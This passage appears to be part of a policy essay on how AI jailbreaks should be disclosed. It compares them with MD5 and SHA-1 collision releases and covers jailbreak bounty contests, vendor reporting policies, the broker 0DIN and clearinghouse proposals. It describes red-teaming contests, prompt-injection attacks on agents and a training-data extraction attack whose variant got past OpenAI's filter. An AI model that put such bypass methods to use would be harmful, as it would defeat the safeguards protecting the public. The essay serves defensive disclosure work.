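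The organiser must also choose between a live service and a test copy. Anthropic used a test copy and left the filters unchanged throughout the public round, so that everyone attacked the same target. On its live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters, and updated the filters when it found a weakness. The test site also had an automatic grader that told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic acknowledged that both differences made the challenge easier than a real attack.

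A test copy keeps the contest away from customers, but a correct answer about chemical weapons is as dangerous from a demonstration site as from the real product. Gray Swan's medical clerk was safer to attack because its patients were imaginary. In October 2026 the company began a contest with $300,000 in prizes, in which entrants hid instructions in material that an agent would read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI, one of the sponsors, describes the targets as production systems, meaning the software that surrounds models in real products. Kahn reports that the tests took place in sealed-off environments, so the contest used realistic software in an artificial setting.

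A deadline gives the organiser a set time to announce results, whether good or bad. But safeguards change with every new model, so people may learn little about this year's product from last year's result. A standing programme such as OpenAI's can keep up with these changes, but it has no end date when the public expects a report. Gray Swan has instead repeated one of its contests six times between late 2025 and August 2026, so outsiders can compare the results over time.

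### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize can be weak evidence that a product is safe, though companies may be tempted to present it as proof of safety. Four entrants had got through in Anthropic's public round after seven days, but if the company had closed the site after five, it could have said truthfully that hundreds of people had tried and none had won.

The closed round, in which nobody won, is also weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the later version. Testers in the public round found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that average rate, testers in the closed round would have had a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The prototype may have been stronger, since it refused so much, but the contest results alone can't establish that.

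An unclaimed prize is more reassuring the more likely the contest was to produce a jailbreak if one existed. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a system has a universal jailbreak, and a 60% chance that the contest would produce it if so. If nobody wins, the observer should lower the 80% to 62%. If the contest had a 95% chance of producing it, the observer should lower the 80% to 17%. These numbers are invented, and people would disagree about all of them for a real system.

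An organiser can test how well a contest finds weaknesses by including a target with a known one. If entrants break that target quickly and fail on the new one, their failure is stronger evidence that the new one is secure. Anthropic's later tests worked somewhat like this, because they included its older filters, which participants did break. But a contest can still miss an attack that exists. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's participants had missed, and the 2010 challenge ended without anyone publishing an attack as fast as the one that Xie and Feng held in reserve.

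Money affects who looks for attacks. If a jailbreak takes 567 hours of work, the lowest average consistent with the tests of Anthropic's latest filters, a $50,000 prize would work out to about $88 an hour for a team certain to win. A team with a one-in-ten chance could expect about $9 an hour, and might reasonably do something else. The people who still try may be enthusiasts, beginners or people who can do the work much faster. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were both able and willing to attack leading models as the work became more technical.

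Someone with a jailbreak may also leave the prize unclaimed because they dislike the secrecy terms, hope to sell the jailbreak for more elsewhere or intend to use it. Others report to a different buyer. 0DIN, a separate bounty programme for AI flaws, claimed in 2026 that it already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5. A developer whose own prize is unclaimed might not know about any of them.

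If the judging was sound, a claimed prize proves that at least one person could break that version of the system under those rules. An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret, because it mostly shows that the entrants did not report a success with the time and money on offer.

### Offering money for a second jailbreak

A researcher who found a universal jailbreak for a popular chatbot could copy the 2010 challenge quite closely. The researcher would demonstrate the jailbreak to a trusted tester, withhold the prompt and publicly offer $10,000 for a different universal jailbreak.

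A prize for an independent jailbreak could produce useful evidence. Outsiders can't check a withheld jailbreak the way they could check the colliding MD5 pair, but an independent jailbreak would prove that the chatbot's safeguards can fail. It would not prove that the original jailbreak worked. A researcher who had made up the original claim could pay for a real jailbreak and cite it as confirmation.

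A researcher with several withheld jailbreaks could also estimate how many exist in total. If the researcher has ten, and entrants find eight that include four of those ten, the entrants have found 40% of the researcher's collection. If they have also found about 40% of all jailbreaks, the total is about 20. The true number is probably higher, because everyone tends to find the easy ones. If the entrants found only jailbreaks new to the researcher, that would suggest that a very large number exist and that there is little point in keeping any one of them secret for long.

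The offer would also put pressure on a developer that is slow to respond. A researcher who has had no reply may feel that only publicity will work, and a public deadline would be hard for the company to ignore. But publishing test results, as FAR.AI did, creates much of the same pressure without paying anyone to produce another attack.

The risks are much greater than they were for MD5. Stevens could look for a collision on his own computers without affecting anyone else. People looking for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot have to practise on the product itself, and most of what they produce will fall short of the prize. In Anthropic's contest, entrants needed more than 300,000 exchanges to produce one universal jailbreak, and all 339 whom Anthropic counted got past the first question. In an unofficial contest, such partial successes would give people whom nobody had vetted dangerous answers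 from a live product. The developer would also have no way to distinguish contestants from criminals using the contest as cover.

The researcher also could not force contestants to keep their answers private. A contestant who published a jailbreak as openly as Stevens published his attack would give everyone a tool that might work on several companies' models. The researcher could promise to pay only for confidential reports, but $10,000 would do little to stop someone who would rather be famous. Anthropic accounts for this danger in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking. One of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It is highest for a public jailbreak and zero for one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

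Anyone may attack MD5, but a private individual cannot authorise strangers to attack a company's service. The rules that companies set for finders also fit badly with a public challenge. In a February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written notice, and forbids them to demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The policy excludes tests of Anthropic's models, so a jailbreaker might not be breaking it, but would not be protected by it either. Contestants could lose their accounts or face legal trouble, and the person offering the prize could not protect them.

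An open-weight model removes some of these problems. Contestants can attack their own copies without affecting a live service, much as cryptographers attack MD5. But a published jailbreak might remain useful to attackers for years, since downloaded copies remain unpatched. Using a harmless made-up secret as the target would prevent dangerous answers during the contest, though the winning jailbreak might still work on dangerous questions afterwards.

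For a hosted model, the researcher would do better to give the original jailbreak to the developer and the $10,000 to an organiser such as Gray Swan. The organiser could get the developer's consent, run the contest on a test copy and require entrants to submit their jailbreaks privately. It could then compare the entries with the withheld jailbreak and publish how many people tried, how long they took and how many different attacks they found. An unwilling developer could refuse to take part, so this arrangement would remove most of the pressure on it. If the developer refused, the researcher could still publish test results to inform customers of the weakness without paying strangers to exploit it.

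## Who receives the withheld details

As far as is publicly known, Xie and Feng didn't show anyone their 2010 method. MD5 had no owner to repair it, and certificate issuers and software makers could stop using MD5 without knowing how the attack worked.

Showing the method in confidence to an independent cryptographer might still have been useful. The cryptographer could have checked whether it threatened SHA-1, and later judged whether Stevens's attack was "completely new".

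A deployed AI system usually has a developer who can repair it, so a researcher can report a jailbreak to the developer without making it public. This makes secrecy easier to defend than it was in 2010, but only if the developer accepts the report and acts on it.

### The disclosure policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors to find out how many accept reports about AI flaws. They compiled the vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories, published by the market research company Gartner. The vendors include developers of large models, but also many firms that sell AI applications or data-science tools. For each vendor, the team searched bounty platforms, the web, the vendor's own site and the standard file in which many websites list a security contact.

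They found policies for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting security flaws, not even an email address. The team may have missed a few channels, but it reasonably expected that a researcher trying to report a flaw would have missed them too.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues sorted 422 passages from these policies by theme. To check their method, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team also counted how often the policies accepted or rejected particular kinds of flaw:

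| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies rejecting it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (an attacker's instructions in what the system reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaks therefore comes from only 11 policies, three of which accepted them. Most of the 264 vendors took no position on jailbreaks. The largest group, 115 vendors, had a policy that did not mention AI. Of these, 49 used a bounty platform whose forms include AI flaws, so a researcher could file a report without knowing whether the vendor wanted such reports. A vendor may still repair AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as the maker of the programming tool Cursor had done.

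Google gave two reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and complete mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for a conventional security programme, which protects a company and its customers from intruders. But someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot may not harm the company or its customers. The likely victims are people who have never used the product, whom security programmes were not designed to protect.

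The second reason is weaker, because a company that cannot stop every jailbreak may still be able to stop a particular one. OpenAI made a similar argument when it excluded problems that "cannot be fixed directly", though it has since offered rewards for jailbreaks through its biology bounties. Piao and colleagues found it worrying that vendors were releasing products they admitted they could never fully fix.

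The survey is somewhat out of date. The team used archived policies to track changes from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty programme, to August 2025. At least twenty companies made AI-related changes in 2024 alone. The survey first appeared in September 2025 as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, and Piao posted a revision in January 2026. The version prepared for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium has the same headline figures, which do not reflect the channel for hacking jailbreaks that Anthropic opened in the summer of 2026.

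### Reports to the leading developers

For someone with a universal jailbreak, the policies of a few leading developers matter more than the average across 264 companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, reporting meant joining a confidential bounty programme.

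Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is unlawful. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and neither option lets the user describe the method that produced the answer. Without the method, a developer may not learn enough from one bad answer to block the next.

SpaceXAI provided an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The report included screenshots with redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, but a person who gets no further reply cannot tell whether a fix is coming or when it would be safe to publish.

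Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding to reports. In 2024, legal scholars warned that written records of a model's risks could help people who later sue the developer for negligence. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond. An understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the person who sent it keeps a copy.

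Even organisations with good contacts have trouble getting developers to act on their findings. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write, slightly too strongly, that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons directly. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme but gives an email address for reporting them. In the policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It also promises not to take legal action against people who research and report flaws in good faith, though it alone decides who has done so. These protections may not cover jailbreaks reported by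 email.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew of bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

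### Proposals for a better channel

Most proposals adapt coordinated disclosure from software security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, called for a version designed for machine learning to replace an approach they described as largely ad hoc. They defined a "flaw" as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, which covers jailbreaks. The finder would still report a flaw privately to those who could fix it. Other work around the same time argued for legal protection for finders.

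In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested a more limited change in the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they proposed Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, in which developers accept reports of jailbreaks, alongside bounty programmes that also pay for them. The developer would remain responsible for the repair. The two agencies warned that developers need mature security and disclosure processes first, or they might mishandle the reports.

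As Infosecurity Magazine reported, the agencies also advised developers to define the scope clearly, fix weaknesses they already knew about before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They left open how public the programmes should be and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several models. With a clear scope, reporters would know what kind of testing the developer wants. But neither Rowe nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions a safe harbour among the principles.

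In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for an intermediary, summarising a proposal that 34 specialists had made in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard report naming the system, describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifying the policy it violates. If the flaw concerned a model's answers, the report should also include figures on how often the bad answers appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, application makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

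*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could decide where to send each report. Recipients would subscribe to tags, so Meta might receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency might receive every report about effects on cybersecurity.

Longpre and Appel proposed anonymous reporting and a safe harbour for the finder. Under the safe harbour, a company would commit not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the finder had broken its published testing rules. This matters because a company's ordinary terms of service may forbid the activity that reveals a flaw. In the survey of 264 vendors, only 18% of the policies that did not mention AI had a safe harbour, but policies that mentioned AI were more than twice as likely to have one.

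A researcher covered by a safe harbour may escape a lawsuit but still lose access to the model, unless the company also promises not to close accounts. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so someone who tests a jailbreak on five companies' models needs five of them. No company can permit something that is illegal in itself, such as possessing sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gave guidance on such material.

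Some of the people behind the 2025 proposal have since built part of it. In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free website that turns a finder's answers into a standard report. The form has six required fields and shows others only when relevant. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the site directs the finder to the authorities instead of accepting the material. The finder can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list. At launch, the site was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

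The CERT Coordination Center is one possible recipient. Its experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their products, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then help the developers share defences. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish with credit and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often it received jailbreaks for each model, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

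Until such a body exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements. Finders still could not publish full prompts or harmful answers, but they could inform governments and other affected developers at once, and later describe their work in general terms. Developers would also publish their grading standards, and finders who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that existing safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks, but extending them is not among the four measures they ask developers to take immediately.

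| Proposal | Who receives the report | Who else learns of it | What protects the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination centre, March 2025 | the centre | affected companies and agencies, later the public | safe harbour, anonymity |
| British programmes, September 2025 | the developer | left open | a clear scope |
| FLARE-AI, July 2026 | organisations the finder chooses | others, if a recipient alerts them | anonymity, control over recipients |
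| Clearinghouse, August 2026 | the clearinghouse | affected developers and governments at once, later the public | limited confidentiality, credit, independent grading |

The British plan is the easiest to start because a developer can set up a programme without anyone else's agreement. Few people need to see the jailbreak, too. But the developer decides how serious its own flaw is, and a company that has advertised its safeguards may be reluctant to classify a jailbreak as universal. An outside grader would help, provided it did not depend too heavily on the developers who paid for it.

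The proposals also differ on whether finders must identify themselves. Longpre and Appel would let them report to developers anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check finders' identities. Anonymity protects people who fear lawsuits or losing their accounts, but it also makes a confidentiality agreement hard to enforce.

Anonymity seems an acceptable risk for most reports, because the finder already has the jailbreak and refusing the report would not take it away. An identity check matters more when the clearinghouse pays a reward or shows the finder something new, such as another researcher's prompt or a developer's planned defence. The clearinghouse could check identities only in those cases and accept other reports anonymously.

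### One jailbreak, several developers

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described universal jailbreaks in leading models as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on three of the four leading models it was first tested on. If the developer of only one of these three models had received the report, criminals could have used the jailbreak on the other two while that developer fixed its model.

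The finder currently has to tell each company separately. Zhu and colleagues estimated that filling in the forms to report to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Eight of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* comparison coordinated with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found that recipients did not share reports by default.

Confidentiality agreements can make the problem worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons bounty may also report it to a rival. Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks explicitly permits this, and in its general bug bounty policy Anthropic promises never to restrict the reporting of similar flaws to other organisations. The rules are therefore least clear for weapons, where an unreported jailbreak could do the most harm.

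Reporting a flaw to several companies does not guarantee that they will all fix it. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and Anderson reported an attack that worked on various commercial language models but received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. A well-known coordinator with a public record of response times might have had more success than two academics.

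Developers can also share findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member cannot assume that the others will hear of it.

A company may hesitate to warn its rivals about a jailbreak. If it fixes the problem first, it can advertise a safer product while competitors remain vulnerable. It may also not want them to know that its own model failed. A neutral coordinator could reduce this reluctance by sending each company only the results for its own model. But a company that receives a warning may still guess that its rivals have the same flaw and try the prompt on their products.

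Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company has a 2% chance, an invented figure, of leaking the prompt before the repair. With twelve recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% if the leaks are independent. A coordinator should therefore not send the full prompt to everyone on a list. It could first test which models are vulnerable, give their developers the prompt, and send other companies only a general warning.

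FLARE-AI's possible recipients include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive, so recipients need to be chosen with particular care. Publication is useful for a flaw that the public needs to know about immediately, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. But a working jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons should go only to organisations that will keep it private.

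Deciding whom to tell is harder with open-weight models, because only the people running existing copies can protect those copies. A hosting service or a company with a public chatbot may be able to add a filter, so the wider list of recipients that Longpre and Appel proposed makes sense for these models.

Governments could also receive the details. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after that June's dispute over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US officials of significant jailbreaks. An agency can press a slow developer and warn others, but it may also want to keep a useful jailbreak for its own intelligence work. Requiring that the affected developers be told at the same time would limit that temptation.

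### Jailbreaks held by a broker

A finder can also sell a jailbreak to a broker, who decides what happens to it next. The best-known example for AI is 0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It accepts reports of flaws in many companies' widely used models, including jailbreaks that the companies' own bounty programmes exclude.

Under 0DIN's terms, updated in October 2026, a finder can first send a summary to learn whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it would earn. If the finder then submits the details and the two sides sign a contract, 0DIN tries to contact the affected company and gives it an overview. The company receives the full report only if it opts in. Finders can stay anonymous in public, but 0DIN requires government identification before it pays them.

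0DIN publishes a model flaw when it decides, at its "sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. In August 2026, its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. The page also advertised "hundreds of days of early access" for paying customers.

The 767 hidden reports may describe fewer than 767 dangerous jailbreaks, because 0DIN also accepts lesser problems, such as ways to make a chatbot reveal its operator's instructions, and several reports may exploit the same weakness. But since 0DIN's rule is to publish after a flaw has stopped mattering, many of the hidden attacks presumably still work somewhere.

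The main argument for selling early access is that customers need protection before the developer fixes the model. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on another company's model. The bank cannot retrain the model, but it can test its chatbot against known attacks and add filters. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* page offers a collection of tests, as well as software for detecting attacks. If the developer refuses to treat jailbreaks as flaws, the bank may have nowhere else to get this information.

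Sales also pay for research. A broker with paying customers can reward finders whom developers turn away and who might otherwise post a jailbreak on social media or sell it to criminals. 0DIN says developers make their repairs using the same reports that it sells, so customers' money may help protect people who buy nothing.

Ordinary software security offers a precedent. Under the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, the initiative notifies the maker of a flawed product and may at the same time send protective filters to customers of its parent business, TrendAI, which it presents as a way to protect them before a repair is available. A filter is safer to distribute than a report, though, because it can block an attack without explaining how to carry it out. A skilled customer might work backwards from the filter to the flaw, but that takes more effort than copying a prompt, which a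 jailbreak report may contain.

Selling the reports themselves is therefore harder to justify. Each new customer is another place a prompt could leak from, and a criminal could pose as a customer. The terms that finders accept do not limit who may buy access, although 0DIN's contracts with its customers may. People whose banks or schools do not subscribe remain exposed to attacks that subscribers have paid to know about.

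Selling early access also gives 0DIN a reason to delay publication, because it can charge for a report for as long as the report stays hidden. 0DIN alone decides when a model flaw has stopped mattering. There is no evidence that it has delayed a report for this reason. Waiting until a flaw is harmless is often the responsible choice, and jailbreaks of open-weight models may never become harmless. But when a report has been hidden for a year, an outsider cannot tell whether 0DIN is being cautious or protecting its revenue.

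Selling detection software and filters seems fair, since customers can use them without seeing the jailbreak. Full prompts should go only to people who run an affected system and need to test it. 0DIN could also reduce its conflict of interest by setting a date to announce which models a hidden jailbreak affects and how serious it is, even if it never publishes the prompt. It already follows a fixed timetable for flaws in applications built on AI models.

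## Fixing the flaw, then publishing in full

Two years before Xie and Feng's challenge, Sotirov and colleagues carried out the best-documented staged release of an MD5 attack. They first demonstrated their forged certificate, then published the method after certificate issuers had time to react, and finally released the code.

### The forged certificate of 2008

A browser decides whether to trust a secure website by checking its certificate, which a company called a certification authority has signed. Sotirov and colleagues bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL, an authority that still signed with MD5. They had designed it to have the same MD5 hash as a second certificate, which RapidSSL never saw, so RapidSSL's signature was valid on both. The second certificate made its holder a certification authority too. With it, the team could have issued a trusted certificate for any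 website.

The attack took four weekends of attempts, about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and $657 worth of certificates. RapidSSL signed the certificate on 3 November 2008, and the team announced the result on 30 December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin. By then it had informed browser makers, including Microsoft and Mozilla.

The team published an outline of the attack and both certificates, so anyone could check that the hashes matched. It withheld the improvements to the collision search that had made the attack possible. The basic method had been public since May 2007.

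The forged certificate was itself dangerous, so the team gave it an expiry date in August 2004, so that browsers would reject it, and kept the private key needed to sign with it in a safe place. Anyone who wanted to see the demonstration had to set their computer's clock back more than four years. Without these precautions, a leak would have been hard to contain, because the forged certificate had no room for the address where browsers normally check whether the issuer has cancelled a certificate.

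Only a few companies had to act. The cryptographer Hal Finney, summarizing the findings of Sotirov and colleagues on a mailing list, named six certificate authorities that still used MD5 in 2008. Of the 30,000 certificates the team collected, about 9,000 had MD5 signatures. RapidSSL had issued 97% of those, or about 29% of the whole sample.

Finney also explained why a change by the issuers would be enough. The attack needs a new signature from an issuer that uses MD5, so nobody could carry it out once all six had stopped using it. Their customers could keep their old certificates, and ordinary users did not have to install anything. An issuer that needed more time to replace MD5 could give its certificates random serial numbers, so that an attacker could not predict their contents. These changes could not protect against a forgery made earlier, but the team thought one was unlikely to exist.

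Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates within a day of the announcement. It promised to stop using MD5 in its other new certificates by the end of January 2009 and offered to replace old ones for free.

Sotirov and colleagues estimated that a team of highly skilled researchers with experience in the area would need at least a month to copy their work. Verisign's deadline fell almost exactly a month after the announcement, so even a fast rival would have had little time to attack Verisign. The team published its paper on 11 March, 71 days after the announcement, and its code on 16 June, 168 days after the announcement. The extra three months probably made little difference to experts, who could work from the paper, but they delayed people who needed a finished program. The team had not originally planned to release the code, but changed its mind because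 the major authorities had moved away from MD5 almost half a year earlier.

The 2008 team timed its release according to what certificate issuers did, whereas Xie and Feng set a deadline of 1 January 2013, regardless of whether anyone had stopped using MD5 by then.

If publication waits for a fix, somebody has to judge when the fix is complete. Sotirov and colleagues could collect certificates from websites to see who still used MD5, but that would probably not have revealed the licensing service that Microsoft had overlooked. Setting a publication date in advance avoids this judgement and keeps a slow company from delaying publication forever, but that date may come before the flaw is fixed.

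### SHA-1 and a 90-day wait

Part of the release of the first SHA-1 collision had a fixed date. In February 2017, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented two PDF files with different contents but the same SHA-1 hash. The search took about nine quintillion (2^63) SHA-1 computations. Its first phase would have taken 6,500 years on a single processor, and its second 110 years on a single graphics card.

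The team published a paper on its techniques immediately. But following Google's disclosure policy, it planned to withhold one program for 90 days, until 24 May. CWI described this program as a generator that would let anyone make pairs of lookalike PDF documents.

Within three days, somebody else had put such a generator online. This was possible because, as Goregaokar (2017) explained in *Clarifying Misconceptions About SHAttered*, all the heavy computation had gone into the opening sections of the two published files. The team had designed these sections so that a PDF reader would display one of two images, depending on the file's opening. As with MD5, two colliding openings still collide after someone adds the same data to both, so anyone could reuse the published openings with two new images, without repeating the computation.

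According to Goregaokar, a collision without this switching mechanism would have taken about the same effort. The team could therefore have proved its point with a pair of files much less useful to a forger. Xie and Feng's 64-byte messages had no such mechanism, and publishing them revealed far less.

The protections the team offered on the first day probably did more good than the delay. Gmail checked files for the collision automatically, and a free tool let other people test their own. Colliding PDFs were easy to detect because all those made this way begin with one of two known openings. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues noted on the project's website, *We have broken SHA-1 in practice* (2017), that Firefox had stopped accepting SHA-1 for website certificates on 24 February, the day after the announcement. ERCIM News reported that by August an improved detector was running by default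 in Git, GitHub, Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive.

The team knew of no malicious use of the attack, but the two PDFs it published as proof caused an accident. Subversion, a system for storing versions of source code, used SHA-1 to recognise duplicate files. When someone added both PDFs to the repository of WebKit, a browser engine, the repository became corrupted. Keeping the generator secret could not have prevented the corruption, since the two published files were enough to cause it. Subversion's developers later released versions that were immune.

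*Google's SHA-1 countdown clock could undermine enterprise security*, published in Dark Reading, called for a slower schedule, with a paper after 90 days and the code later. It argued that documenting a collision would be enough to speed up the move to better hash functions. That may be true, but a later paper would not have stopped the independent generator either. Stevens (2018) eventually released programs for computing such collisions from scratch, in *GPU code for the first SHA-1 collision attack and two freestart attacks*, but running them still takes a great deal of hardware.

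### HAWK

Immediate full disclosure is much easier to defend when nobody uses the broken system yet. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

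Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code and notified NIST's public mailing list. The designers therefore had four to eight weeks to study the attack in private, and they helped verify it.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code worked only on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target for attacks. On a 96-core server, it recovered a working key in just under four hours on average. For HAWK-512, which the designers had proposed for real use, the estimated work needed for an attack fell from 2^150 to 2^108 operations. That is about four trillion times less, but still far too much for any existing computer.

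The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. On the scheme's website, *Hawk*, they explained that simple repairs such as doubling its parameters would make it uncompetitive with other schemes. Withdrawal solved the problem completely because nobody had deployed HAWK.

Secrecy might not have lasted long in any case. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daniël van Gent, who had worked on an earlier line of attack, thought only one modest step had been missing.

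In the same announcement, Anthropic reported a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It withheld the details because it was still checking them, not for security reasons. The attack put no one's data at risk, since the weakened version has 13 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 24.

Anthropic acknowledged that a model may someday find a flaw in a cipher that people rely on, and that this case would be harder. It did not propose a rule for that case, and asked academia, government and industry to help work one out.

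| Attack | Published first | Withheld | Released later | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate, 2008 | certificates and an outline | improved method and code | paper after 71 days, code after 168 | six certificate issuers |
| One-block MD5 collision, 2010 | a colliding pair | the method | a different attack, in 2013 | anyone still using MD5 |
| SHA-1 collision, 2017 | two PDFs and a paper | a PDF generator | planned after 90 days | browsers, file services and others |
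| HAWK, 2026 | paper and code for the small version | nothing of importance | not applicable | HAWK's designers |

### Blocking a prompt and repairing a model

The developer of a hosted AI model can act as quickly as Verisign did, by adding a filter within hours, but checking whether the change worked is much harder. Anyone could see which hash function a new RapidSSL certificate's signature used, whereas an AI model that refuses one prompt may not refuse the next.

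In 2023, researchers led by Google DeepMind found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised during training. According to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*, they extracted several megabytes of this text for $200. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, after OpenAI had issued a patch.

The researchers published the prompt. 404 Media reported in *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data* that they believed it was now safe to share the finding, and that publishing it openly would bring the problem necessary attention. When 404 Media tried the attack, ChatGPT refused the request, which suggested that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

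The researchers, however, believed that OpenAI had blocked their exploit without removing the underlying vulnerability, Security Affairs reported. That vulnerability was ChatGPT's memorisation of a significant part of its training data. On their page *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, they wrote that training a chatbot to behave well "hides memorization". The patch also may not have reached every copy of the model, since The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test on Microsoft's cloud service in which one version still seemed vulnerable.

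OpenAI then added a filter, but a close variant of the attack got past it. Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* explains that the company's engineers used the variant to extract memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported it to OpenAI in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the problem, made further repairs, and then let Dropbox publish before the end of the disclosure period it had requested.

Publishing the 2023 paper in full gave both criminals and Dropbox a starting point for finding the same variant, and Dropbox's report led to a second repair. Other companies also learned from the paper that a well-behaved chatbot may still contain text its developer would rather not release, which they could not have learned from a silent patch. The researchers' decision seems right to me however one weighs these effects.

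But that judgement depends on how much harm the remaining flaw could do, and would be much harder to defend for a prompt that produced weapons instructions.

Blocking one prompt does little to protect a model when researchers have a general method for finding more jailbreaks. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute developed such a method for models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, calls it the strongest approach of its kind and credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find.

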